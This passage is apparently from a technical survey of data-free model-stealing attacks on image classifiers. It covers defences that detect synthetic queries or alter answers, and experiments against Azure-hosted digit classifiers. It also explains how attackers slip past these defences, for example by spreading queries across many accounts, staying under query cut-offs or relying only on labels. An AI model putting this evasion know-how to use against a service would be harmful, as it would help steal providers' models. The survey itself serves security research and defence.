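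Generators trained from scratch produce 32-pixel images directly, so no shrinking removes their artifacts. They also enlarge the image fewer times, since going from a grid 4 pixels wide to 32 takes three doublings, compared with eight to reach 1,024. Frank and colleagues attribute the weaker artifacts in their smaller images to this smaller number of steps. When the artifacts are weak, a detector can still use the images' strange content. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the forensic findings to query streams. In its tests, a detector working on raw pixels caught 97.4% of images from DFME, which it had been trained on, but only 56.9% of those from QUDA, which uses a pre-trained GAN.

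A detector can also flag legitimate customers. Wang and colleagues counted the output of two photo-enhancement networks as synthetic, one that sharpens low-resolution photographs and one that brightens pictures taken in the dark. A customer who uses such software on photographs before sending them might therefore look like an attacker.

### Whether artifacts are unavoidable

Frank and colleagues call the artifacts a structural problem of generators that turn a small code into a large image. Removing the enlargement steps would mean giving up the compact code or training the whole network at full resolution, which they considered infeasible for the foreseeable future. They also tried to train the artifacts away, once with a second discriminator that operated on frequencies and once with a penalty on unrealistic spectra. Either the addition had no effect or training collapsed. *On the detection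 of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* takes the broader view that any method of creating images leaves traces of its operations.

Durall and colleagues had more success with a similar penalty. In their restoration experiment, it could not correct the spectrum when the network had one or three layers of filters three pixels wide, but it greatly reduced the distortion with three layers of filters five pixels wide. When they added the penalty and larger filters to GANs that generated faces, the spectra came close to those of real photographs and training became more stable. Wang and colleagues also expected detection to get harder, since no GAN of the time had been trained until its discriminator could no longer tell real images from fake ones.

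The mathematics supports Durall and colleagues on the narrow point. Enlarging an image by inserting zeros always copies its spectrum, but an ideal filter would remove the copy exactly, so the marks left by enlargement are a property of present designs. Ricker and colleagues list explanations for the marks other than enlargement, including a built-in bias of convolution layers and poor guidance from the discriminator, and say that researchers have reached no consensus.

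Synthetic images probably always retain some trace of their generator, but that doesn't help a defender much. A generator can produce only a small fraction of all possible images, so a perfect test exists in principle for someone who knows the generator. A service doesn't know which generator the attacker uses, and it needs a test that still works after images are compressed and shrunk and that almost never flags a legitimate customer.

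## Defence experiments: detecting synthetic queries and altering the answers

A provider that suspects theft can cut the client off, or keep answering but make the answers less useful as training data. Model-Guardian, the defence by Yang and colleagues, does both. It identifies suspicious queries by the traces that generators leave in images.

### How Model-Guardian judges an image

Model-Guardian first turns each query into gradients of a pre-trained network, as LGrad does. It then passes these gradients to three classifiers, each trained on 20,000 synthetic images and 20,000 real ones. The synthetic images came from DFME's generator for the first classifier, ProGAN for the second and the diffusion model ADM for the third. If any of the three classifies a query as synthetic, Model-Guardian treats it as hostile.

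Yang and colleagues tried several networks for computing the gradients and also gave the classifiers plain pixels. The table averages the results over images from seven attacks: DaST, MAZE, DFME, the soft-label DFMS, DisGUIDE, Dual Student and QUDA.

| What the classifiers examine | Synthetic images caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 72.5% | 8.0% |
| Gradients of a ResNet-18 | 78.9% | 5.8% |
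| Gradients of CLIP | 86.1% | 4.9% |
| Gradients of ProGAN's discriminator | 89.7% | 4.9% |
| Gradients of StyleGAN's discriminator | 94.9% | 4.1% |

The discriminators probably do best because they were originally trained to tell real images from generated ones. Gradients help most with images from generators that weren't represented in the classifiers' training set. They raised detection of QUDA's images from 56.9% to 91.7%, but detection of DFME's images, which were in the training set, rose by only one percentage point.

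The false positive rate varied from 2.3% to 6.1% across the seven attacks, even though the attack doesn't affect how a detector treats real images. With 10,000 real images per test, the spread is too large to be due to chance. The tests probably used different photographs, in which case a service's false positive rate will depend on the images its customers send.

### Detectors that judge a batch

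Three earlier detectors, PRADA, SEAT and FDINet, examine a series of queries from one client. PRADA measures how far each new query lies from the client's earlier ones and tests whether these distances follow a normal distribution, as they supposedly do in legitimate traffic. SEAT gives similar-looking images similar codes and counts near-duplicates. Both are suited to detecting attacks that start from a few real images and alter them repeatedly.

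*FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) detects suspicious queries using the victim's own internal features. For each class, it stores "anchors", which are training images that the victim classifies with high confidence. For a CIFAR-10 victim, it compares a query's features at five layers with those of 100 anchors from the predicted class, which gives 500 distances. A small classifier then checks whether these distances look like those of the training data. FDINet raises an alarm if the classifier flags more than 47% of the queries in a batch of 50. It uses batches because the classifier is unreliable on single images. In the paper's tests, the classifier flagged about a third of legitimate CIFAR-10 queries.

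Yang and colleagues compared all four detectors on batches. The first two columns give the range over the seven attacks, and the last two give averages over images from seven GANs and six diffusion models.

| Detector | Attacks, batches of 50 | Attacks, batches of 500 | GAN images, batches of 50 | Diffusion images, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0% | 13–32% | 0% | 0% |
| SEAT | 9–14% | 54–81% | 15.3% | 5.0% |
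| FDINet | 86–94% | 95–100% | 90.7% | 81.0% |
| Model-Guardian | 97–100% | 98–100% | 98.4% | 97.0% |

With batches of 500, PRADA flagged 34% of the legitimate batches, a higher share than for any of the attacks. At that size, SEAT wrongly flagged 6%, and the other two detectors at most 2%.

FDINet's results are respectable given that its classifier was trained only on real images, while the training data for Model-Guardian's classifiers included examples from a stealing attack, a GAN and a diffusion model. The gap between the two detectors is widest on diffusion images, in tests where both flagged 1% of legitimate batches. But those tests measured only detection, and none of the seven attacks used a diffusion model. Shrinking diffusion images to 32 pixels for a CIFAR-10 victim may also weaken the traces.

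### Adding the same number to every probability

When Model-Guardian flags a query, it still returns probabilities, but flatter ones. It adds a constant $r$ to each of the $K$ class probabilities and rescales them to add up to one:

$$p_i'' = \frac{p_i + r}{1 + Kr}$$

Suppose a ten-class victim gives "cat" a probability of 0.91 and each other class 0.01. With $r=0.5$, the denominator is 6. The probability of "cat" becomes $1.41/6=0.235$, and each of the others becomes $0.51/6=0.085$. "Cat" was 91 times as likely as each other class and is now less than three times as likely, but it is still the top prediction.

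Yang and colleagues also tested this step without the detector, giving every client altered answers. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of DFME's clone fell from 88.1% to 53.5%, and that of DisGUIDE's clone fell from 94.0% to 61.2%. Even $r=0.05$ reduced the accuracy of DFME's clone to 71.2%, while values above 0.5 made little further difference. The formula is one-to-one, so in principle it destroys no information. The experiments therefore measure how much the alteration weakens attacks that don't try to undo it.

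An attacker who uses only the top class loses nothing, because the order of the classes doesn't change. DisGUIDE had reached 87.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8 million hard labels, far higher than its accuracy with 20 million sets of altered probabilities. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observed the same with three other methods of altering probabilities. The label-only attack DFMS-HL produced a clone with 84.7% accuracy without a defence, and between 84.0% and 84.3% against them.

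The defence can affect customers who use the confidence scores, even though the service's measured accuracy stays at 95.54%. Yang and colleagues conclude that legitimate users notice nothing, which holds for customers who read only the label or the ranking. But a customer who accepts predictions with confidence above 0.8 and sends the rest to a human reviewer would have to review every wrongly flagged image.

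### What the cut-off contributes

Model-Guardian, using the detector, the altered answers and the cut-off together, kept the accuracy of every CIFAR-10 clone between 10.6% and 14.9%, where guessing gives 10%. The same seven attacks reached 35.2% to 94.0% without a defence. On CIFAR-100, no defended clone exceeded 9.6%.

Most of this comes from the cut-off. Once a client has sent 50,000 queries, Model-Guardian ends the service if more than half of them look hostile. The attacks had budgets of 10 or 20 million queries, so a client cut off at 50,000 can use at most 0.5% of its budget. DFME would complete 28 rounds of training instead of about 11,000.

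In one test, Yang and colleagues kept the detector and the cut-off but left the answers unaltered. The five attacks they tried reached between 14.0% and 18.9%, and altering the answers lowered these results by only another three to five points. Blocking every account at 50,000 queries would have stopped these attacks about as well, but the detector lets legitimate customers send more than that.

In the same tests, DisGUIDE's clone reached 45.3% when the detector examined pixels, far more than it got from 50,000 unaltered answers. The cut-off therefore can't have operated at 50,000 queries in that run, so under the stated rule the detector must have flagged fewer than half of them. This is hard to reconcile with the separate detection test, in which the detector caught 76% of DisGUIDE's images. The generator changes during an attack, so its early images may have been harder to detect than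 those in the test.

Several recent attacks, including QEDG, Stealix and the one by Shi and colleagues, can produce a CIFAR-10 clone with 30,000 queries or fewer, before the cut-off applies. All three work with hard labels, so the altered probabilities wouldn't hinder them. Model-Guardian might therefore fail to stop these attacks even if it flagged nearly every image they sent.

A lower limit would help, and the batch results suggest that 50 queries are often enough to recognise an attack. Yang and colleagues chose a high limit to avoid cutting off customers by mistake, which is a reasonable worry if false alarms cluster on particular customers. If false alarms affected 4% of images at random, the chance of more than 25 in 50 images would be negligible, and the worry would be unfounded.

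### When nearly all queries are legitimate

Detection experiments usually use equal numbers of hostile and legitimate images, but a real service receives far more legitimate ones. Suppose it receives a million queries a day and one in 1,000 is hostile. The figures below apply Model-Guardian's average rates to those queries.

| | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1,000 | 949 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | about 41,000 |

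Only about 2% of the flagged images come from a thief. For half of the flagged images to come from a thief, the detector's false positive rate would have to be below 0.1%, less than a fortieth of the rate Yang and colleagues measured.

The service therefore cannot act on single images in any way that would upset a customer, but it can act on accounts, because about 95% of a thief's queries trigger the detector, compared with only about 4% of an average customer's. Most customers' rates differ from that average, though, and one who runs every photograph through enhancement software could consistently have most of their queries flagged. A 4% average would also result if one customer in 25 had every image flagged and the others had none.

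Yang and colleagues assume that legitimate users send natural, real images. This is reasonable for a service that identifies plants from photographs, but already doubtful for one that sorts advertisements, screens uploads or labels illustrations, because people make such pictures with the same generators that an attacker would use. The detector would correctly identify these images as synthetic but mistake the customers who sent them for attackers. Yang and colleagues blurred and compressed some training images, which may help the detector handle ordinary editing, but they report no false positive rate for enhanced or generated images from legitimate users.

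The problem also occurs outside images. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found that customers' evaluation scripts in real chat traffic looked like extraction, and found no usable detector when hostile accounts made up 2.5% or less.

### Watching where the queries go

DiMEx, the attack that searches Stable Diffusion's latent space, sends realistic pictures, which are hard to detect by looking for unnatural content. The same paper proposes a defence, the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble (HSE), which makes two checks. First, the service keeps several small models, each trained on part of its data, and flags a query if too few of them predict the same class as the main model. The second check looks for a steady direction in a client's successive queries. If $h_t$ is the list of the main model's internal features for query $t$, the step from the previous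 query is $v_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$. HSE averages the cosine of the angle between successive steps over a window of queries and raises an alarm if the average is high.

Against DiMEx on CIFAR-10, HSE cut the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 21.6%. The first check alone cut it to 55.4% and the second alone to 41.2%, while PRADA cut it to 61.2%. HSE lowered the service's accuracy for legitimate users by 1.4 percentage points and raised its response time from 12.4 to 14.2 milliseconds.

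The reasoning behind the second check contains a mistake. *DiMEx* treats legitimate traffic as a random walk and gives its expected score as about 0. In a random walk each step is independent of the last, but with unrelated queries it is the positions that are independent. Suppose the features scatter around their mean with total variance $\sigma^2$. Two successive steps share the point $h_t$, which enters the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so

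$$\mathbb{E}[v_t\cdot v_{t+1}] = -\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|v_t\|^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

and the cosine is typically about $-\tfrac12$. Put simply, a query with unusual features is usually followed by a more ordinary one, so the path doubles back.

This mistake needn't weaken the defence, because legitimate traffic is further from a steady drift than the paper supposes. It is less clear why DiMEx should drift at all. Within each cloud of random variations on an image, the path should double back in the same way, and between clouds the search may jump in any direction. The paper reports the drop in the attack's success but not the scores of hostile and legitimate clients, which would show whether DiMEx drifts. It also gives no false positive rate. The check might flag a customer who submits the frames of a video in order, since those images do change steadily.

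### Random answers for suspects

Flattening the probabilities doesn't change the top label. Two other defences return wrong labels to suspected attackers. This also works against label-only attacks, but it does more harm to a customer the service suspects by mistake.

Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, judge each query by its distance from the training data. They fine-tune a vision transformer, an image network that had learned from a large public collection, on the victim's training images. They then record the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of its features for each class. A query with features $x$ counts as foreign if

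$$\min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(x-\mu_c)$$

exceeds a threshold. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which measures distance relative to how widely the class itself spreads in each direction. The service answers about 70% of foreign queries at random and the rest correctly.

On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the accuracy of DFME's clone from 88.4% to 22.5%. The accuracy of DisGUIDE's clone fell from 94.2% to 24.3% with soft labels and from 87.5% to 27.3% with hard labels. The service's own accuracy also dropped, from 95.5% to 91.8%. Since a random answer is right one time in ten, this loss of 3.7 points implies that the detector mistook roughly 6% of the legitimate test images for foreign ones, if those images were about as easy to classify as the rest.

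Gurve and colleagues defend this loss of accuracy by comparing it with the loss under Adaptive Misinformation, an earlier defence that gives misleading answers to every foreign query. In their tests, Adaptive Misinformation held DFME's clone to 14.0% accuracy but cut the service's accuracy to 77.2%. In earlier tests by Yang and colleagues, it lowered the service's accuracy by less than a point but left DFME's clone at 82.0%. A defence with an adjustable threshold can look strong against cloning or harmless to the service depending on the setting, so a clone's accuracy means little without the service's accuracy.

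D-ADD avoids most of this trade-off by judging a client's recent queries together. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, keep the features of each account's last 16 or 32 queries and group them by predicted class. They compare each group with the training images of that class and add up the differences:

$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\Big[\,\|\mu_c-m_c\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_c+S_c-2(\Sigma_cS_c)^{1/2}\big)\Big]$$

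Here $n_c$ of the $N$ queries belong to class $c$, $m_c$ and $S_c$ are their mean and covariance, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are those of the training images. The first term grows as the mean of the queries moves away from that of the training images, and the second grows when the queries are spread more widely or more narrowly than the training images. With a single feature, the bracket reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the training images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the queries have mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, the bracket equals $9+0.25=9.25$. When the total exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random label.

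D-ADD has the best results of any defence here against label-only theft. On CIFAR-10, it held DFME's clone to 10.5% accuracy and the label-only DFMS clone to 10.2%, about what guessing would give. It held a clone trained on CIFAR-100 photographs to 12.4%, compared with 87.1% without a defence. The service's accuracy fell by no more than 0.4 points on any of the five datasets. D-ADD's window is far shorter than Model-Guardian's 50,000 queries, so it can respond while a small-budget attack is still under way. However, Mei and colleagues didn't test it on Stable Diffusion pictures, which are realistic and may lie much closer to the training images than DFME's patterns do.

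Mei and colleagues accounted more fully than most for the difference between customers' pictures and training images. For the CIFAR-10 victim, their legitimate queries were STL-10 photographs of the same kinds of object, and their hostile queries were CIFAR-100 photographs. They set each detector to let 95% of legitimate queries through. A simple test of the victim's confidence then missed 58% of the hostile queries, compared with 34% when the legitimate queries came from CIFAR-10 itself. Switching from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 raised D-ADD's miss rate from almost zero to 5.7%.

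That comparison resets the threshold for each kind of customer, which a service can't do in advance. In the theft experiments, Mei and colleagues set the threshold by the service's accuracy on its own test images. A customer whose photographs differ from these images could exceed the threshold in window after window and receive random labels throughout, which the reported loss of accuracy wouldn't reflect.

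### Defences that don't track clients

Model-Guardian's cut-off, HSE's drift check and D-ADD all depend on knowing which queries come from the same client. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, judge every image separately by how probable it is. Their density model is a network $f$ that moves a legitimate image $x$ gradually and reversibly to a point $z_0$ of ordinary Gaussian noise. Because the path is reversible, the program can compute the density of the image from that of the noise:

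$$\log p(x)=\log p_0(z_0)-\int_0^1 \operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}(z_t,t)\Big)\,dt$$

The integral corrects for how much the path stretches or squeezes the space around it. FlowGuard blocks any query that scores below a threshold. In one example, five CIFAR-10 images scored between about 8,500 and 16,900, while five synthetic queries from MAZE scored about −1,400.

FlowGuard is meant for systems that detect intruders in energy networks, but the tests used CIFAR-10. It caught 96.5% of MAZE's queries and all of DisGUIDE's, but also blocked 17% of legitimate ones. At that rate, it would block 170,000 legitimate queries a day in the base-rate example above. A better threshold might reduce the number, because FlowGuard ranked every DisGUIDE query as less probable than nearly every legitimate one. The evidence is thin, with 200 hostile and 200 legitimate queries and a single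 run per condition. Schwarzer and colleagues caution that density models sometimes give higher scores to images unlike their training data than to images like it, as models trained on CIFAR-10 have done with pictures of house numbers.

In the same tests, FDINet flagged 53% of legitimate queries and barely distinguished MAZE's queries from legitimate ones. Schwarzer and colleagues scored each query separately, without the vote FDINet was designed to use, so this result contradicts the earlier figures less than it seems to.

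Cheng and colleagues go further and give up detection altogether. Most defences, they argue, presume that hostile queries look foreign, which becomes less reliable as attackers gain access to broad collections of relevant data. Their defence, MISLEADER, replaces the victim with a model $d$ that should be accurate but hard to copy. Training pits it against a simulated thief $S$:

$$\min_d\max_S\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(V(x),d(x))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[L(S(\tilde x),d(\tilde x))\big]$$

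The first term keeps $d$ close to the original victim $V$ on training images $x$. The second rewards $d$ for answers that the simulated thief fails to reproduce on cropped, distorted and recoloured copies $\tilde x$, which stand in for the real thief's queries. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The service trains three such models with different architectures and returns the average of their probabilities.

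The accuracy of DFME's clone on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.4% to 40.7%, while the service's accuracy rose from 94.9% to 95.5%, probably because three models together make fewer mistakes than one. The defence was again weaker against hard-label attacks, with DFMS-HL's clone falling only from 84.7% to 71.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.6% to 55.8% on CIFAR-100. Cheng and colleagues justify the mixture of architectures partly by a bound on the difference between the clone's error on real and synthetic images. The bound grows with the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of images, but it is an upper bound, so raising it doesn't necessarily increase the error. Their experiments support the design better, since clones were most accurate when they shared the defended model's architecture.

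The table lists the four defences with comparable CIFAR-10 results. Three of them were tested against a label-only attack, which was DisGUIDE for MisGUIDE and DFMS for the other two.

| Defence | DFME's clone | Label-only clone | Accuracy of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-Guardian | 88.1% → 11.8% | not tested | 95.5%, unchanged |
| MisGUIDE | 88.4% → 22.5% | 87.5% → 27.3% | 95.5% → 91.8% |
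| D-ADD | 91.1% → 10.5% | 89.0% → 10.2% | 94.3%, unchanged |
| MISLEADER | 87.4% → 40.7% | 84.7% → 71.0% | 94.9% → 95.5% |

### Attackers who know the defence

Nearly all these results come from attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. An attacker who expects a defence may behave differently, and experiments are needed to measure how much that helps against an image classifier, because Karchmer's theorem doesn't establish this. Of the image-classifier defences described here, only FDINet and D-ADD were tested against attackers who knew how the defence worked, and both papers report that it still held. Schwarzer and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues name such tests as future work. Yang and colleagues, Gurve and colleagues and the DiMEx paper report none against their own defences.

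Defences that track individual accounts are also vulnerable to attackers who use several accounts, as most of the defences' designers admit. Yang and colleagues concede that Model-Guardian can't resist a group of accounts working together, though the altered answers would still hinder the group somewhat. Mei and colleagues estimate that evading D-ADD would take thousands of accounts, because its window is so short. Yao and colleagues built a test for colluding accounts, which treats two clients as partners if their average feature distances don't differ significantly. It identified partners with more than 91% accuracy, but it could also flag two unrelated customers who photograph the same kind of thing.

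Schwarzer and colleagues directly measured the effect of spreading queries across accounts. PRADA caught about 84% of hostile queries when they came from one account and none when they came from 100, while FlowGuard's results did not change. But the attack used only 200 queries in total, so each of the 100 accounts sent two, too few for any statistical test of a client's behaviour to work. A DFME attack of 20 million queries spread over 100 accounts would still send 200,000 from each.

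## Tests against classifiers hosted in the cloud

Several papers on data-free stealing attack an online service as well as a model on the researcher's own computer, where queries are free and immediate. They usually present the online attack as evidence that the threat is practical. The strength of this evidence depends largely on who trained the online model. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) contrasts two Google services. Customers were meant to train the Prediction API on their own data, while Google had trained the Cloud Vision API on large amounts of its own. A researcher who trains a hosted model and then attacks it knows the training data, the classes and the right test set, none of which is available to someone attacking Cloud Vision.

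The published data-free tests on hosted classifiers appear to cover one provider, Microsoft Azure, and one task, recognizing the handwritten digits of MNIST. Judging from the papers, the researchers set up every victim model themselves.

### The digit classifier from Azure's tutorial

Zhou and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests with DaST, the attack whose generator has a separate branch for each class. They deployed the example MNIST model from Azure's machine-learning tutorial as a web service and used only its outputs. The Azure model classified 91.93% of the test digits correctly, which is poor for MNIST. The small LeNet network that Zhang and colleagues trained reached 99.27%.

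The clone had five convolutional layers. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy on the service's probabilities and another on its labels alone, as they had done with an MNIST network of their own. They then used each clone to build adversarial examples. The table gives the results for examples made by altering a digit in many small steps along the clone's gradient. The last row gives the results when a network trained on the real MNIST images replaced the clone.

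| | Own network, probabilities | Own network, labels | Azure model, probabilities | Azure model, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the clone | 97.82% | 83.95% | 79.35% | 90.75% |
| Examples causing any mistake | 96.36% | 64.61% | 96.42% | 98.35% |
| Examples causing a chosen mistake | 57.22% | 29.18% | 50.21% | 71.15% |
| Any mistake, network trained on real digits | 85.70% | 85.70% | 66.25% | 66.25% |

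The label-only clone reached 99% of the Azure model's accuracy, and nearly all its adversarial examples fooled that model. Even the adversarial examples from the clone with 79.35% accuracy succeeded 96.42% of the time, so accuracy again poorly predicts how useful a clone is for further attacks.

### Why labels did better than probabilities

An attacker who sees probabilities should do at least as well as one who sees only labels, and Zhou and colleagues found this when they attacked their own network. On Azure, the attacker who saw only labels did better. They attribute this to the simplicity of the Azure model, and say that the clone trained on probabilities overfitted.

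However, their comparison changed the loss as well as the information the clone received. The label-only clone minimised the cross-entropy, while the clone trained on probabilities minimised the distance between its probabilities and the victim's. A confidently wrong clone corrects itself much more slowly with the distance loss. Suppose there are two classes, the victim is certain, and the clone gives the correct class a probability of 0.01. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the clone's two raw scores is then 0.99 for the cross-entropy and 0.014 for the distance. The number of queries may have differed too, because the success rate levelled off after 20 million queries with labels and after 2 million with probabilities.

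The loss can't fully explain the difference, since the same two losses ranked in the opposite order on the laboratory network. A later experiment also suggests that the Azure model itself plays a part. In *DST*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2022) attacked the same example model with their own method and with reruns of older ones. The table shows how often adversarial examples made the model predict the wrong digit the attacker had chosen.

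| Attack on the Azure model | With probabilities | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| DaST | 52.18% | 68.85% |
| MAZE | 50.23% | 59.83% |
| DST | 56.39% | 75.90% |

Against an AlexNet trained on MNIST, DST's rate was higher with probabilities (64.82%) than with labels (31.94%), the reverse of the Azure result. Something about the Azure model seems to make its probabilities less useful than its labels, at least for deep clones.

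Microsoft's Chinese-language Azure tutorial on training and deploying an image classifier, *教程:使用示例 Jupyter Notebook 训练和部署图像分类模型*, uses logistic regression and gives the training time as about two minutes. Logistic regression typically gets about 92% on MNIST, so Zhou and colleagues probably deployed this kind of model. Its boundary between any two digits is flat, which makes it easy to learn from labels. A five-layer network that also has to match the probabilities must reproduce how they vary across synthetic images that look nothing like digits, and small errors there may reduce its accuracy on real ones. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

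### How little it takes to fool a linear model

If the victim was a logistic regression, the transfer rates are also less impressive than they look. Such a model gives each digit $i$ a score $w_i\cdot x+b_i$ and picks the highest. Adding a pattern $v$ to the image changes the lead of digit $i$ over digit $j$ to

$$(w_i-w_j)\cdot(x+v)+b_i-b_j=\big[(w_i-w_j)\cdot x+b_i-b_j\big]+(w_i-w_j)\cdot v$$

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so a pattern that turns one 3 into an 8 pushes all other 3s towards 8 by the same amount. An attacker needs to learn only a few directions, whereas a deep network's gradient can point in a different direction for each image.

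*Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), from the group behind DaST, also demonstrated this weakness. The attack searches for a single pattern to add to every digit, starting from 500 real images and using only the labels that the Azure example model returns. In each of 500 steps, it tried adding and subtracting an altered pattern and kept whichever version caused more mistakes. The final pattern fooled the model on 83.08% of digits, and a version that altered random pixels fooled it on 44.88%.

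The patterns were about the same size as DaST's alterations. Zhou and colleagues report that the examples that succeeded 98.35% of the time had alterations with an average size of 4.72, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical change of 17% of the brightness range at each of the 784 pixels, compared with about 2% in their CIFAR-10 tests. They call the alterations small, but a person would probably notice them on a digit.

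In principle, the attack could have used far fewer than 20 million queries. A logistic regression for ten digits has $10\times(784+1)=7{,}850$ parameters. Each set of probabilities gives nine independent numbers, so the equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues would need about 873 queries. The attacker would have to guess that the victim is a logistic regression, but a wrong guess would waste fewer than a thousand queries.

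An attacker who only wants adversarial examples may need fewer queries without cloning the classifier. Zhou and colleagues compared DaST with the Boundary Attack, which queries the victim repeatedly while altering one image. The Boundary Attack succeeded every time and took 671 queries per image on average. At that rate, 20 million queries would produce about 30,000 adversarial examples, three times the size of the MNIST test set. Cloning requires fewer queries only if the attacker wants more examples than that. The paper points out that DaST's queries are also harder to trace, because DaST sends a different image each time, whereas the Boundary Attack sends long runs of nearly identical images.

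### DST on the same model

Wang and colleagues designed DST to need fewer queries, noting that many online platforms count the queries from each IP address as a defence. The attack changes how the clone learns in two ways.

The clone learns the relations between answers as well as the answers themselves. For a batch of $B$ images, let $t_j$ and $s_j$ be the outputs of victim and clone on image $j$. The loss is

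$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{B}\mathrm{KL}(t_j,s_j)+\mathrm{MSE}(A^T,A^S),\qquad A^T_{jk}=\|t_j-t_k\|,\quad A^S_{jk}=\|s_j-s_k\|$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two tables of distances. A batch of 500 images gives 124,750 distances without any further queries. They contain no information beyond the 500 answers, though they do change which errors the clone corrects most strongly. With hard labels, the victim's distances reduce to whether two images received the same label.

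DST also lets the clone's structure adapt to the victim. The clone starts as a ResNet-34, a series of blocks, and a small gate before each block controls whether that block runs. The clone of a simple victim should therefore be simpler.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each part on the Azure model, using its probabilities. They report the share of adversarial examples that caused any mistake and the number of queries used in training.

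| Attack | Examples that fooled the Azure model | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference between the outputs only | 55.92% | 30 million |
| KL divergence only | 70.28% | 30 million |
| KL divergence and relations | 83.24% | 13 million |
| Full DST, with gates | 95.02% | 9 million |
| DaST, rerun | 92.48% | 20 million |
| MAZE, rerun | 93.95% | 30 million |

Both additions helped considerably within this program. The gates' contribution makes sense if the victim was linear, because a 34-layer clone would then have far more capacity than it needs. But DST beats the older attacks by only one to three points, so its main advantage is that it needs fewer queries. Even 9 million queries would be enough for nearly 13,000 runs of the Boundary Attack, which took 702 queries per image in these tests and succeeded 99.32% of the time.

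The comparison with the original DaST result is uncertain because the DST paper reports identical success rates in two tables but attributes them to different ways of making adversarial examples. The paper also gives no clone accuracy on the Azure model, so the test measures how well DST's clone helps to fool the service but not how well the clone would replace it.

### Models that Azure trained on uploaded digits

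Pei and colleagues uploaded MNIST to Azure Custom Vision, a service that trains a classifier on a customer's images. Microsoft doesn't disclose the resulting model's architecture or weights, so the researchers knew the training data but not the network. This is a harder and more realistic test than attacking a tutorial model whose code is public.

Pei and colleagues' attack, QEDG, spreads its synthetic images along the clone's decision boundary and needs only labels. With a ResNet-18 as the clone, it reached about the same accuracy after 20,000 queries as another attack, DFTA, did after 100,000, and it kept improving with more. Pei and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't state them. In their laboratory test on MNIST, QEDG also did better than DFTA, with a quarter of the queries.

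Zhang and colleagues report a much stronger result for IDEAL, the attack that reinitializes its generator in every round. Their LeNet clone exceeded 98% accuracy after 10,000 queries to an Azure service trained on MNIST. They say they followed DaST's settings, but the victim can hardly have been the same model. DaST's victim had 91.93% accuracy, and a clone that learns only from that model has no obvious way to beat it by six points. Pei and colleagues say their own use of uploaded MNIST images is consistent with the IDEAL experiment, which suggests that IDEAL's victim was also trained on uploaded data.

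The figure is still hard to accept, because in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory test, IDEAL reached only 96.32% with 25,000 queries against a LeNet, which had the same architecture as the clone. It would be surprising if an unknown hosted model were easier to copy. If the Azure experiment used IDEAL's published code, the real number of queries would also be above 10,000 because of the uncounted copies that Rosenthal and colleagues found.

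| Attack | Victim | Answers used | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | Azure tutorial model | labels | 20 million | 90.75% accuracy, 98.35% of examples transferred |
| DaST | Azure tutorial model | probabilities | 2 to 20 million | 79.35% accuracy, 96.42% transferred |
| DST | Azure tutorial model | probabilities | 9 million | 95.02% transferred, accuracy not given |
| IDEAL | Azure model trained on MNIST | labels | 10,000 counted | over 98% accuracy |
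| QEDG | Custom Vision model trained on MNIST | labels | 20,000 | level with DFTA at 100,000 |

All of this evidence comes from MNIST, which barely tests an attack because a clone can learn most of the task from pure noise. A hosted CIFAR-10 classifier would have been a harder test, and CIFAR-10 is just as easy to upload.

### Models that the provider trained

None of these experiments targeted a classifier that a company had trained on its own data and sold to the public. Shi and colleagues name Google Vision AI as an example of a service exposed to model extraction, but the victim models in their main experiments are networks trained on public datasets. Zhuang and colleagues came closer by attacking a classifier of sexual content, but that model was publicly available and the attacker had one real image of each class.

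Researchers have good reasons to avoid commercial models. Copying their own model harms nobody, and they can measure the clone's accuracy properly because they have the test set that matches the victim's task. Nobody outside Google can compute a clone's accuracy on the images that Google used to test Cloud Vision. An outsider could measure how often the clone agrees with Cloud Vision on other photographs, but the result would depend on which photographs they chose.

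*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* describes an earlier attack on Clarifai's image-recognition service that gives some idea of how much harder a commercial model might be. The attackers knew nothing about the model or its training data. They built adversarial examples on a group of networks trained on ImageNet, without querying Clarifai, and only 18% of the examples aimed at a particular wrong answer worked. The label-only DaST clone had achieved 71.15% on the Azure digits. The two figures aren't comparable as measures of cloning, since the first attack made no clone, but they show why success against a ten-digit model is weak evidence of success against a service with a broad range of categories and unknown training data.

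A data-free attacker would also have to find out what the classifier's categories are. DaST, IDEAL and QEDG need at least the number of categories in advance, which is ten for MNIST. A general image-recognition service may have thousands of labels and return several for the same picture, and the attack would then have to treat the answers differently.

### What happens to an image on its way to the model

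In a laboratory attack, the generator's output goes straight into the victim as precise pixel values. A hosted service may accept only ordinary image files, resize them and return rounded scores. The Azure papers don't measure the effect of any of these steps, but simple arithmetic shows that they matter for DFME, the attack that estimates the victim's gradient.

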